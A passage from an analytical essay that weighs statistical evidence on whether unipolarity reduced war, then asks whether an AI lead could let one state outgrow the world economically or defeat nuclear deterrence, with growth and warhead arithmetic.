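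Monteiro had partly anticipated this in a footnote. He noted that some scholars thought wars had become less deadly, but he found it hard to say how much of the change was due to the number of great powers. Part of it might come from the American decision to build expensive forces that lose few soldiers. In *The Sources of Conflict under Unipolarity* (2014), he accepted that there had been relatively little international conflict overall but a great deal of American military activity. When Wohlforth and colleagues held a roundtable in 2015, he and Wohlforth no longer disagreed much about the numbers, and Monteiro allowed that the net effect of the Soviet collapse on world peace might be "unascertainable".

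The years after the invasion of Iraq strengthened Wohlforth's case. Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, found no interstate war between 2003 and 2020, with the arguable exception of the fighting between Russia and Ukraine. He thought the world had not gone seventeen years without one since before Napoleon. His dataset uses a threshold of 500 battle deaths, which is lower than the Correlates of War threshold, so it would include wars slightly too small for that list.

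That period has ended, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden, which recorded two conflicts between states in 2023, four in 2024 and eight in 2025, the most in any year since its figures begin in 1946. Its threshold is much lower, at 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year, and it calls a conflict a war only at 1,000. The eight therefore include the short clash between India and Pakistan as well as the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) recorded 65 conflicts in 2025 with a state on at least one side, also a record, and 13 of them were wars, the most since 1992.

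| Violence in 2025 | Conflicts | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Between states | 8 | At least 94,700 |
| Between a state and an armed group | 57 | At most about 58,000 |
| Between armed groups | 75 | About 14,500 |
| Attacks on civilians | – | About 76,500 |

The first two rows combine Uppsala's count of 94,700 deaths in the Russia-Ukraine war with the total of about 153,000 battle deaths in conflicts involving states from *Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026). That one interstate war caused more than three-fifths of the battle deaths. Most of the killing of civilians took place in Sudan's civil war, which has little to do with Wohlforth's or Monteiro's theories.

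Wohlforth's claim about individual risk has held up better than his claim about the number of conflicts, which no longer holds if unipolarity has lasted until now. About 244,600 people died in organized violence in 2025, or roughly 3 in every 100,000. During the Second World War, battle deaths alone averaged more than 100 per 100,000 people a year. But 2025 was still deadlier than any other year since the end of the Cold War except 1994, the year of the Rwandan genocide, and 2022.

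The United States has also added to its own total. Its 2026 war against Iran very probably passes the threshold of 1,000 deaths, since *The Peace That Never Came*, a website that compiles conflict data, counts 3,334 killed in the first 31 days. The conflict with Venezuela probably falls short. If the world is still unipolar, the United States has fought five wars against other states in 37 years of unipolarity, or about 14 per 100 calendar years. That rate is somewhat lower than in Monteiro's first 22 years but still twice the bipolar rate.

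### American interventions short of war

A threshold of 1,000 deaths leaves out most of what the US military does abroad. The Military Intervention Project, a dataset by the political scientists Sidita Kushi and Monica Duffy Toft, covers US interventions from 1776 to 2019 and has no minimum number of deaths. Its 392 cases include threats, displays of force and covert operations as well as wars, according to Responsible Statecraft (2022). Kushi and Toft (2023), in *Introducing the Military Intervention Project*, report that half the cases date from 1950 or later and more than a quarter from after the Cold War.

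Those shares imply at least 98 interventions between 1991 and 2019, or 3.4 a year, and at most 98 between 1950 and 1990, or 2.4 a year. The yearly rate rose by at least about 40 percent. In an earlier count, *Why is America Addicted to Foreign Interventions?* (Toft 2018) found 46 interventions between 1948 and 1991 and 188 between 1992 and 2017, which is about a sevenfold increase in the yearly rate. How researchers define an intervention, and when they count a series of operations as one case, can evidently affect the measured increase more than the actual change in US activity does.

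The direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, used a statistical model that allowed for the influence of earlier interventions on later ones, and still found a significant increase in US interventions after 1990. They cautioned that unipolarity may lead the unipole into more disputes without making the whole system more violent, which is close to what remains of Monteiro's claim after the corrections to his table. However, they compared this period only with the Cold War, so their results do not show how the United States compares with the great powers of the nineteenth century.

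Toft and Kushi also report, in *The Roots of Washington's Addiction to Military Force*, that the share of American armed disputes started by an adversary fell steeply after the Cold War, especially after September 2001. This fits poorly with Monteiro's account of defensive dominance, in which a frightened minor power usually moves first by arming or testing the unipole's limits. It fits better with a superpower that intervenes more because nobody can stop it. The two explanations are hard to distinguish in a dataset, though, because if a minor power secretly builds weapons and the unipole then threatens it, the unipole may appear to have started the dispute.

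### Could the quiet be chance?

Even a real fall in the number of large wars does not prove that the causes of war have changed. Wars in the Correlates of War data range from 1,000 to 16.6 million combatant deaths. When a few wars account for most of the deaths, there will be long stretches without a war that large even if the risk stays the same.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested whether the decades after the Second World War were such a stretch. He used the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003, an average of one every 1.91 years. He defined the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, compared with five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

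Clauset then simulated many histories, keeping the dates of all 95 wars but giving each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. The risk of a large war never changed in these simulations, yet 62 percent of them contained a period of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars. He estimated that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about another century before it clearly differed from chance.

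This standard is demanding because a quiet period anywhere in the 181 years counts as a match, although most people want to know whether one should have followed the Second World War in particular. Clauset also acknowledged that the risk might have changed, though not dramatically. His result therefore shows how little the totals can prove, and leaves open whether war has become less likely.

Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, reached a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic, which the Mershon Center's *An End to War?* summarizes. He counted about two systemic wars (those that engulf the main powers) per century over the past five centuries, or a 2 percent chance each year. The probability of going *n* years without one is then

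0.98ⁿ.

For 70 years this probability is 24 percent, so a peace of that length is unremarkable. It falls below 5 percent, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only after about 150 years.

The same formula gives a 49 percent probability of no systemic war in the 35 years from 1991 to 2025 if unipolarity has no effect. If unipolarity prevented such wars entirely, the probability would be 100 percent, which is only about twice as high. If it halved the yearly risk, the probability would be 70 percent, and the absence of a systemic war would hardly favour that view over the view that unipolarity has no effect.

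Smaller conflicts are more common, so a change in their frequency is easier to detect. In a passage from *Only the Dead* quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), Braumoeller found that, leaving aside the world wars, states started conflicts about four times as often by the end of the Cold War as in 1815, and that the rate then abruptly fell by more than half. He found no downward trend in how deadly wars were once they began. The drop in the rate is the best statistical evidence for Wohlforth because it came when his theory predicts. The rate had been rising for most of the previous two centuries, which is evidence against a steady historical decline in war.

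Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, also found a possible break near the end of the Cold War. They searched for changes in the pattern of battle deaths without choosing dates in advance, and found changes around 1910 and 1950, and less certain ones in the 1830s and 1994. But their data included civil wars, and the 1994 change was clearest when they divided deaths by world population. They linked that change to a theory about the decline of ethnic warfare within states, which Wohlforth did not try to explain.

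Clauset objects to dividing by population because doing so assumes that a war grows with the number of people in the world, wherever they live. The world's population has risen so much in 200 years that the calculation almost always produces a decline. Dividing by the number of pairs of states has the same effect, since new states add pairs much faster than they add wars. Dividing by great-power years, as Monteiro does, distorts the comparison in the other direction, because the denominator is small when there is only one great power and each war raises the rate more.

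### Other reasons for fewer wars

Even if the drop in war after the Cold War was real, unipolarity may not have caused it, because several other possible causes emerged at about the same time. Christopher Fettweis, in *Unipolarity, Hegemony, and the New Peace*, argued that there was little evidence for an American role and that unipolarity and peace had probably just coincided. People readily see a connection between major developments that happen together, especially when the connection flatters them. Fettweis expected the peace to last long after American dominance had ended.

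The recent increase in conflict is a problem for him if unipolarity ended in the 2010s, and for Wohlforth if it did not. Neither can easily explain its speed. The number of conflicts between states quadrupled in two years, while the American lead over China in military spending had been shrinking slowly for at least a decade. A slow change can have sudden effects if other governments notice it late or wait for a good opportunity. But local disputes, such as those between Thailand and Cambodia or Afghanistan and Pakistan, are a simpler explanation for some of the new fighting.

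Nuclear weapons could explain why the most powerful states have not fought one another. But they cannot easily explain why states started fewer conflicts from around 1990, because the two largest arsenals were already decades old by then and most of the states that might have fought one another had no nuclear weapons.

Democracy and trade fit the timing better, since both spread quickly after the Cold War. Reiter attributes much of the peace between states to democracy, trade and international organizations, and thinks the growth of trade in the 1990s reduced conflict between Israel and Jordan and between China and Taiwan. The statistical evidence is mixed. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* re-examined a study of how economic ties affect military disputes, looking at wars instead, and found no effect. But wars between any pair of states are so rare that a statistical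 test could easily miss a real effect. Democracy has not made the United States peaceful. Monteiro found the US record puzzling because other research suggests that democracies settle more disputes without fighting and keep their wars short.

These explanations also overlap with Wohlforth's. Many countries became democratic or opened their markets after 1989 because the Soviet Union had collapsed, and some did so with American encouragement. If unipolarity helped spread democracy and trade, and these reduced war, they are part of how unipolarity reduced war rather than rival explanations. A study that held them constant would underestimate the effect of unipolarity.

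Another possible cause of the drop is the end of the Cold War. Braumoeller thinks that international orders, such as the American-led one in Europe and North America, keep the peace among their own members but make conflict with other orders more likely. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) gives the Cold War as his example. When the Soviet Union collapsed, that source of conflict disappeared, and so did much of the money and weaponry that the superpowers had sent to opposing sides in regional wars. If the Soviet Union had stayed strong but made peace with the United States, the same drop might have happened without unipolarity.

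Historical statistics cannot settle whether a sole superpower keeps the peace, because modern history has had only one, the United States. Monteiro himself thought the unipolar period was too short to test theories about the structure of the international system. Without a second case, researchers cannot separate the effects of American power from the effects of the country's democratic government, its alliances or its distance from other strong states. If China were the sole superpower, it might lack any of those last three.

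More years of data would help only slowly. Clauset told Nautilus in *Why our postwar long peace is fragile* that a model with information on who fought, where and why might need less than the 100 to 140 years that his own test requires. For unipolarity, researchers would need to examine whether governments gave up plans because they expected the United States to intervene, and whether regions where it was more committed saw fewer wars than similar regions where it was less committed. A list of wars is easier to collect and harder to dispute than such evidence, but it cannot show whether a government that did not attack was deterred by the American lead or never meant to attack.

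## Whether an AI lead could create a larger power gap than any before

The United States since 1991 is the only unipole on record, so the evidence about unipoles comes from a country that produced roughly a quarter of the world's output. An AI lead might give one state a much larger share. That depends on how quickly an advantage in AI turns into wealth and weapons, and on how quickly other states can copy it.

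### Earlier leaders and decisive strategic advantage

Britain, the usual example of a dominant power in the nineteenth century, produced only about 9 percent of world output in 1870, by the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, and both France and Russia spent more on their armed forces. The United States was much further ahead in 1945, when it made about half of the world's manufactured goods and produced between a third and a half of total output. Its military spending was also by far the largest, but fell by more than four-fifths in the two years after the war. In the late 1990s it produced over a quarter of world output at market exchange rates and accounted for more than a third of world military spending.

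None of these leads allowed one state to dictate to all the others. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that would allow "complete world domination". A state with such an advantage could secure its preferred outcomes against all others indefinitely, and if it used that power, it would be a hegemon in Monteiro's sense. It might be able to gain the advantage without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a country could do so simply by growing faster than everyone else.

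### AI that speeds up AI research

An AI company can use its models to help build better ones, which then do more of the research on the next generation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" about where this leads. Its supporters think that once AI does most AI research, human ability will no longer limit progress, and even a small lead will grow until nobody can catch up.

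AI has already begun to speed up AI research. In October 2026 Anthropic, a leading American AI company, gave the nonprofit evaluator METR unusually broad access to its work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. But it had no decisive evidence about the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Outsiders also cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the evaluator's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in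 October 2026* (2026).

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took this as strong evidence that AI would soon fully automate AI research, but as weaker evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company with unlimited researchers might still have to wait for chips. The doubling shows that large gains are possible despite limited computing power, but a shortage could still hold back progress later. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are more doubtful. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended problems, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents. Both findings can be right, because writing a good paper unaided is harder than speeding up a laboratory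 where people still choose the direction.

Faster progress does not by itself lengthen a lead in time. Suppose a rival is six months behind, and research doubles in speed once models reach a certain level. In the six months after reaching that level, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. The rival, still working at the old speed, makes half as much, so the gap in capability doubles. The rival then reaches the same level and speeds up too, but it is still six months behind. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* compares this to cyclists on a descent, where a fixed gap in seconds becomes a longer gap in metres. A leader can lengthen its lead in time only if it has something its rival lacks, such as more chips, or if it holds the rival back.

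### An economy that outgrows the others

World output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021) asks whether AI could raise that to 30 percent, which would double output every two or three years. The main reason to think this possible is that a country could build workers instead of waiting for people to grow up. More output would pay for more computers and robots, which would produce more output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs, and concludes that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect a large acceleration.

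Suppose the United States, with 26 percent of world output, grew by 30 percent a year while everyone else grew by 3. After *t* years, the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's would be

(0.26 ÷ 0.74) × (1.30 ÷ 1.03)ᵗ.

The leading country would produce half of world output after four and a half years and 90 percent after about 14. If the other countries began matching its growth rate after three years, its share would stop rising at 41 percent. The table compares this with a Chinese lead, which would start from 16.5 percent of world output at market exchange rates.

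| Time until the others match 30 percent growth | Final American share, if the United States leads | Final Chinese share, if China leads |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 28% | 18% |
| 1 year | 31% | 20% |
| 3 years | 41% | 28% |
| 5 years | 53% | 39% |
| 10 years | 78% | 67% |
| 14 years | 90% | 84% |

The length of the lead matters much more than the economy's starting size. China would need only about two and a half years longer than the United States to reach 90 percent, but a six-month lead would hardly change either country's position. Even a three-year lead would only return the United States to roughly its 1945 share of output, when it still could not control the Soviet Union. If every country kept spending its current fraction of output on defence, a three-year lead would also raise the American share of world military spending from a third to a half, slightly more than its 46 percent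 share in 2006.

The lead would matter even less if growth were slower. RAND, an American research organization, modelled the years from 2025 to 2045 and found that an economy with autonomous AI agents could grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that used AI only as a tool. If the United States had the same advantage over the rest of the world, growing by 6.8 percent a year against 3 percent elsewhere, it would take 29 years to reach half of world output and about 90 years to reach 90 percent.

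### Growth that keeps accelerating

These calculations assume steady growth. Forethought expects growth to keep getting faster after AI can do all human work, including physical work. A lead can then widen even if every country follows the same path. If one economy is 50 percent larger than another and both grow by 3 percent a year, the larger one is 14 years ahead. If both later speed up until output doubles every two years, that 14-year lead equals seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 2⁷ = 128 times as large.

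If output doubles every *D* years, a lead of *L* years multiplies the leader's output by 2^(*L*/*D*). A six-month lead would multiply it by 1.4 if output doubled every year, as Forethought estimates that machines and factories might at first, and by 64 if output doubled every month. A lead of a few months could therefore decide the contest only if factories and robots could reproduce themselves within weeks or months. Forethought thinks this is physically possible in the long run, but no industry has come close.

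Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. If larger economies grow faster and the United States produces a quarter of world output, the countries producing the other three-quarters can trade with one another and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others without trading with them. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share. It says Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now about 1 to 3, so an eightfold increase would make it 8 to 3, or just over 70 percent of world output. The same increase in China's ratio would give it about two-thirds.

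The eightfold figure is probably too high. On Maddison's estimates, Britain's share of world output roughly tripled, from about 3 percent in 1700 to 9 percent in 1870, and an eightfold rise would have to be measured from around 1500. Tripling the American ratio would give the United States half of world output, which is just at the threshold.

The United States and its allies together produce more than half of the world's output, so they could try to outgrow the rest of the world as a bloc. But if 51 of 100 equal economies can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could prevent this. The tariffs of 2025 and the demand for Greenland give American allies reason not to rely on a shared ideology alone.

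A lead might also become permanent if the leader claimed resources that nobody owns yet. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy, and a country that captured most of the rest would stay ahead even after others caught up in technology. This would require industry in space on a scale that does not exist, and other countries would have to let one state take that energy.

### When simulated leads last

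*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) simulated 4,000 contests between a leading economy and a follower, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The simulation tracked the gaps between the two economies in technology, in how widely they used AI, and in hardware. In about 20 percent of the contests, the gaps closed over time, however long the head start was. In about half, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's after 20 years. That share rose from 42 percent with a three-month head start to 60 percent with a two-year one. In the other contests, the gap was slowly widening, but after 20 years the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average.

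These percentages depend on the assumptions, so they are not forecasts. The most important assumption is whether a lead in AI technology helps the leader extend it. Sytsma drew the strength of this effect evenly from a range between −0.30 (the lead fades) and 0.50 (the lead grows). Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 contests assumed self-improving AI. Nearly four in five of these (1,942) ended in a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, nearly all because the leader kept investing its extra income in hardware.

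The upper end of the range also depends on a guess about how much rivals could copy. Sytsma assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the extra speed as an advantage after others had copied what they could. Nobody has data on that fraction. The simulations are most useful for showing how much the size of the gap depends on it, since a large and lasting gap was rare unless AI research accelerated itself faster than rivals could copy the results.

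### New weapons

A state would not need half of the world's output if its weapons were far ahead of everyone else's. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two levels of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state defeat others in conventional and cyber warfare, though their nuclear deterrents would still work. They suggest it might come from a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, or from much better drones. A "strategic monopoly" would also overcome nuclear deterrence and leave rivals at the leading state's mercy.

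Dominance below the nuclear level would be a stronger version of the advantage the United States had in the 1990s. Only a strategic monopoly would clearly be a decisive strategic advantage, and achieving that monopoly depends on whether AI can defeat nuclear forces.

A country that led in AI would have to make weapons as well as design them. AI could greatly shorten the design work that Brooks and Wohlforth found slow, but an air force would still have to test new aircraft, build them in large numbers and train people to use and maintain them. Cyberweapons avoid most of these delays, so they are the most likely source of a sudden advantage. For drones and missiles, a country with a large manufacturing base could gain more from a design than the country that invented it. This would favour China.

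### How other states catch up

Forethought thinks the most serious objection to its argument is that rivals could copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technologies that others had already developed. AI companies also reveal a lot about their methods. OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, included a graph that helped other companies reproduce the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques.

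A rival can also copy a model by paying for access to it and training its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Or it can steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or download them if the model is "open-weight", meaning the developer has published them. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that software may be much easier to copy than the hardware, infrastructure and skilled people behind it. A country that steals a model still needs chips to run it.

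Spying might also be too slow. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that people leak and steal secrets at human speed, so stolen information might be out of date if AI research was moving much faster. The commenter also thought a leader would be harder to hack the further it was into this acceleration. Stolen research methods could plausibly go out of date this way, but the argument is less plausible for finished models, since a stolen copy of last month's best model could do research for the thief as well.

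To stop the copying, the leading government would have to restrict its own companies. In 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours the company had disabled them for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. The order showed that the government could block access quickly, but that doing so could also deprive American users of the models. Keeping up such a policy for the years that the growth example requires would be very expensive.

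Much of the equipment is also in other countries. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Factories and the workers who know how to run them are spread even more widely. Forethought gives the example of American AI systems telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. American companies would compete to sell this service, so German firms might keep much of the profit, and the robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots. The United States could refuse to sell, but it would lose the income and might lose the customers to China.

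The leader may also be slow to use what it has invented. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that where safety matters, people adopt a technology decades after its invention. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues still thought that human and organizational change would set the pace, although they expected AI to keep improving quickly. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding draws a similar lesson from earlier industrial revolutions in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Germany led the new chemical industry of the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook the other powers because it spread new machinery across its economy and trained many more engineers to use it.

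Slow adoption delays the leader's extra growth and gives the follower time to acquire the technology before that growth begins. If Ding is right, the country with the best models in 2026 may not be the one that gains the most from AI.

### The American lead in late 2026

American companies have the best AI models, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. The exact gap is hard to measure because companies keep some of their strongest models unreleased. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of software tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. That length has been doubling about every 3.6 months. On this trend, a model with a six-month lead can handle tasks about three times as long (2^(6/3.6)). This is a large difference for a programmer, but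 it does not mean that the leading country is three times as powerful.

The American advantage in computing power is easier to connect to national power, because a country with more chips can train larger models and run more copies of them. According to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), American firms controlled about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2026 and Chinese firms about 10 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues expect chips to matter for economic power the way population and wealth have, because each chip could do some of the work of a labour force.

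The United States has not consistently tried to preserve this advantage. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers, which gave up some of the lead in return for sales. Chinese companies had also been using advanced chips in foreign data centres. Since 19 November 2026 those chips have required an American licence if the data centre supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. This rule gave up some sales to protect the lead, a choice that a government trying to outgrow the rest of the world would have to make almost every time.

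### Who expects the lead to last

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that democracies might turn their superiority in AI into a durable advantage, which could lead to an "eternal 1991". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself quickly. Both expect research to accelerate sharply once AI takes it over. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which more than half of AI experts thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But the survey concerned only the speed of progress, and if the same acceleration reached China six months later, the United States would not necessarily be left in charge.

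Others expect any lead to be short or partial. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts think espionage would quickly erase it. *The Myth of the AI Race* predicts that the United States will keep the best models while China gains ground in cheaper ones and in applying AI to machines and factories, so that each leads in part of the field. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* predicts a "unipolar AI moment" in only one of its eight possible futures, in which superintelligence is possible, copying it is hard and China is not racing to build it. Even then, China would probably start to race as soon as the United States succeeded.

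Forethought takes a middle position, that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. American policy in 2026 was not such an effort, and at the growth rates in the table, a lead of some months is far too short to produce preponderance. The case for a lasting lead therefore depends on AI research accelerating so much that a few months bring as much progress as years do now. METR's findings make that more likely than it seemed a year earlier, but they come from one company and describe research. So far, neither the American economy nor the armed forces have grown nearly that fast.

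## Whether an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

A country that used AI to produce half of the world's output would still face rivals with hundreds of nuclear weapons. In Monteiro's theory, those weapons keep unipolarity from becoming hegemony, since a unipole able to disarm every other state would end anarchy. While nuclear deterrence holds, the AI leader is a unipole facing major powers it cannot safely attack. All other states become minor powers if deterrence fails, because none would have a plausible chance of avoiding defeat.

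Rendall and colleagues likewise write that a decisive advantage from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could take the world "from anarchy to hierarchy". But a state that can disarm others does not necessarily control them. In the late 1940s only the United States had atomic weapons for most of the period, yet the Soviet army stayed in Eastern Europe. A leader that could disarm everyone but was reluctant to try would be the only great power in a world of minor powers. Monteiro's reasons for expecting war with minor powers would then apply to China and Russia as well as Venezuela. The leader would become a hegemon only when other governments believed its threats and obeyed.

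### How AI might expose nuclear forces

A state deters a nuclear attack with second-strike forces, meaning weapons that would survive the attack and could be used to retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, as quoted by Amadori and colleagues, claims that the military advantage from superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that the argument for racing to build superintelligence assumes it would bring a decisive military advantage, and that it could not bring one while a rival could still credibly threaten nuclear retaliation.

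Hendrycks and colleagues list several ways in which AI might remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. It might make the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide, or pinpoint mobile missile launchers on land. Much better missile defences might stop any missiles that survived a first strike. AI might also assist a cyberattack on command systems, the networks through which a government learns of an attack and orders a response. It might generate elaborate deceptions to confuse an opponent about what was happening, or lead to weapons that nobody has yet imagined.

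These possibilities are more worrying if AI speeds up military research in general. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of ordinary progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one went to sea, submarine detection would already be fifty years beyond what the designers might have expected by the end of its service. This thought experiment is not a forecast, but it shows why a navy that plans decades ahead might struggle to keep up.

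### The forecast of 2006

In 2006, long before modern AI, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that mutual deterrence was ending because the United States would soon be able to destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China in a first strike. American weapons had become more accurate, while Russia's forces had shrunk and its early-warning system had decayed. In their model, a surprise attack on Russian forces at peacetime readiness had a good chance of destroying all of them.

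No American government behaved as if it had this option, and none sent its own forces to fight Russia in Georgia or Ukraine. Perhaps the forecast was wrong, or perhaps American leaders did not trust such calculations enough to risk losing a city. Russia and China also deployed new mobile missiles and submarines. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, Lieber and Press repeated their warning seventeen years later and added that new conventional wars had increased the danger of coercive nuclear escalation.

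Something similar happened during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But it could never have found all of them at once, and the Soviet Union eventually adapted.

### Why a disarming strike is so hard

The political scientist James Fearon gives the most detailed reply to Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that to overcome nuclear deterrence, an AI leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence, and that neither is likely.

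An attacker launching a first strike would have to find the other side's submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stocks of weapons, and destroy them all at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work correctly on the first attempt. Better software would help with only part of this, and nobody can rehearse the whole attack, so even a very capable AI would have no good way to estimate the strike's chance of success.

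The defender can also make the problem harder. It can add decoys, change its routines, or let a commander choose between plans by tossing a coin, which no computer could predict from the information it has. If missile defences improve, the defender can use more missiles or other means of delivery. Fearon notes that Russia appears to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defence.

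Fearon compares some of the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If superintelligence can do anything the laws of physics allow, he argues, there is no point in discussing countermeasures. There would also be little point in racing to build it, because nobody could trust their own government with such power. He is right that people should specify which capability they mean. But specifying capabilities does not rule out the unforeseen weapons that Hendrycks and colleagues mention, and Fearon does not claim to have shown that deterrence is safe against every possible invention.

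Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, so that no computer could do it in a useful amount of time. Intractability results usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and an attacker might manage with a good approximation, but not with one that misses even one submarine.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, reached conclusions close to Fearon's in a 2025 article for *Foreign Affairs*. They discussed each part of a nuclear force in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours.

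| What the leader would have to defeat | How AI could help | What would still stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Picking out faint signals in data from many sensors | Tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, and decoys |
| Mobile launchers | Searching images and intercepted signals much faster | Concealment, decoys and frequent movement |
| Surviving missiles | Predicting their paths and telling warheads from decoys | Less than 30 minutes' warning, and decoys that cost less than interceptors |
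| Command systems | Finding weaknesses in software | Backup systems, and orders prepared in advance |

They consider cyberattacks on command systems the hardest threat to assess, because outsiders know little about the systems' weaknesses or defences. But cutting a government off from its forces might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to launch a response even if its leaders were dead. Missile defence looks the least promising. Winter-Levy mentions an American proposal that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

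*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues, against the sceptics, that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike possible. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) argues that such claims contain a lot of hype, especially when they come from people in the AI industry. There is no direct evidence because no country has ever tried to disarm a nuclear-armed opponent.

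### The arithmetic of 600 warheads

Suppose the leader attacks a state with 600 warheads, about as many as China had in 2025. It destroys 99 percent of them, leaving 6, and its defences intercept 90 percent of those, leaving an expected 0.6. Each of the original warheads then has a 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 chance of landing. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none of them lands is

0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

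So even with performance this good, the leader has a 45 percent chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion. The next table shows, for arsenals of three sizes, the chance that no warhead lands. North Korea has about 50 warheads, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, allowed each side to deploy 1,550.

| Destroyed | Then intercepted | 50 warheads | 600 warheads | 1,550 warheads |
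|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 61% | 0.2% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 95% | 55% | 21% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99.5% | 94% | 86% |
| 99.9% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 99.4% | 98% |

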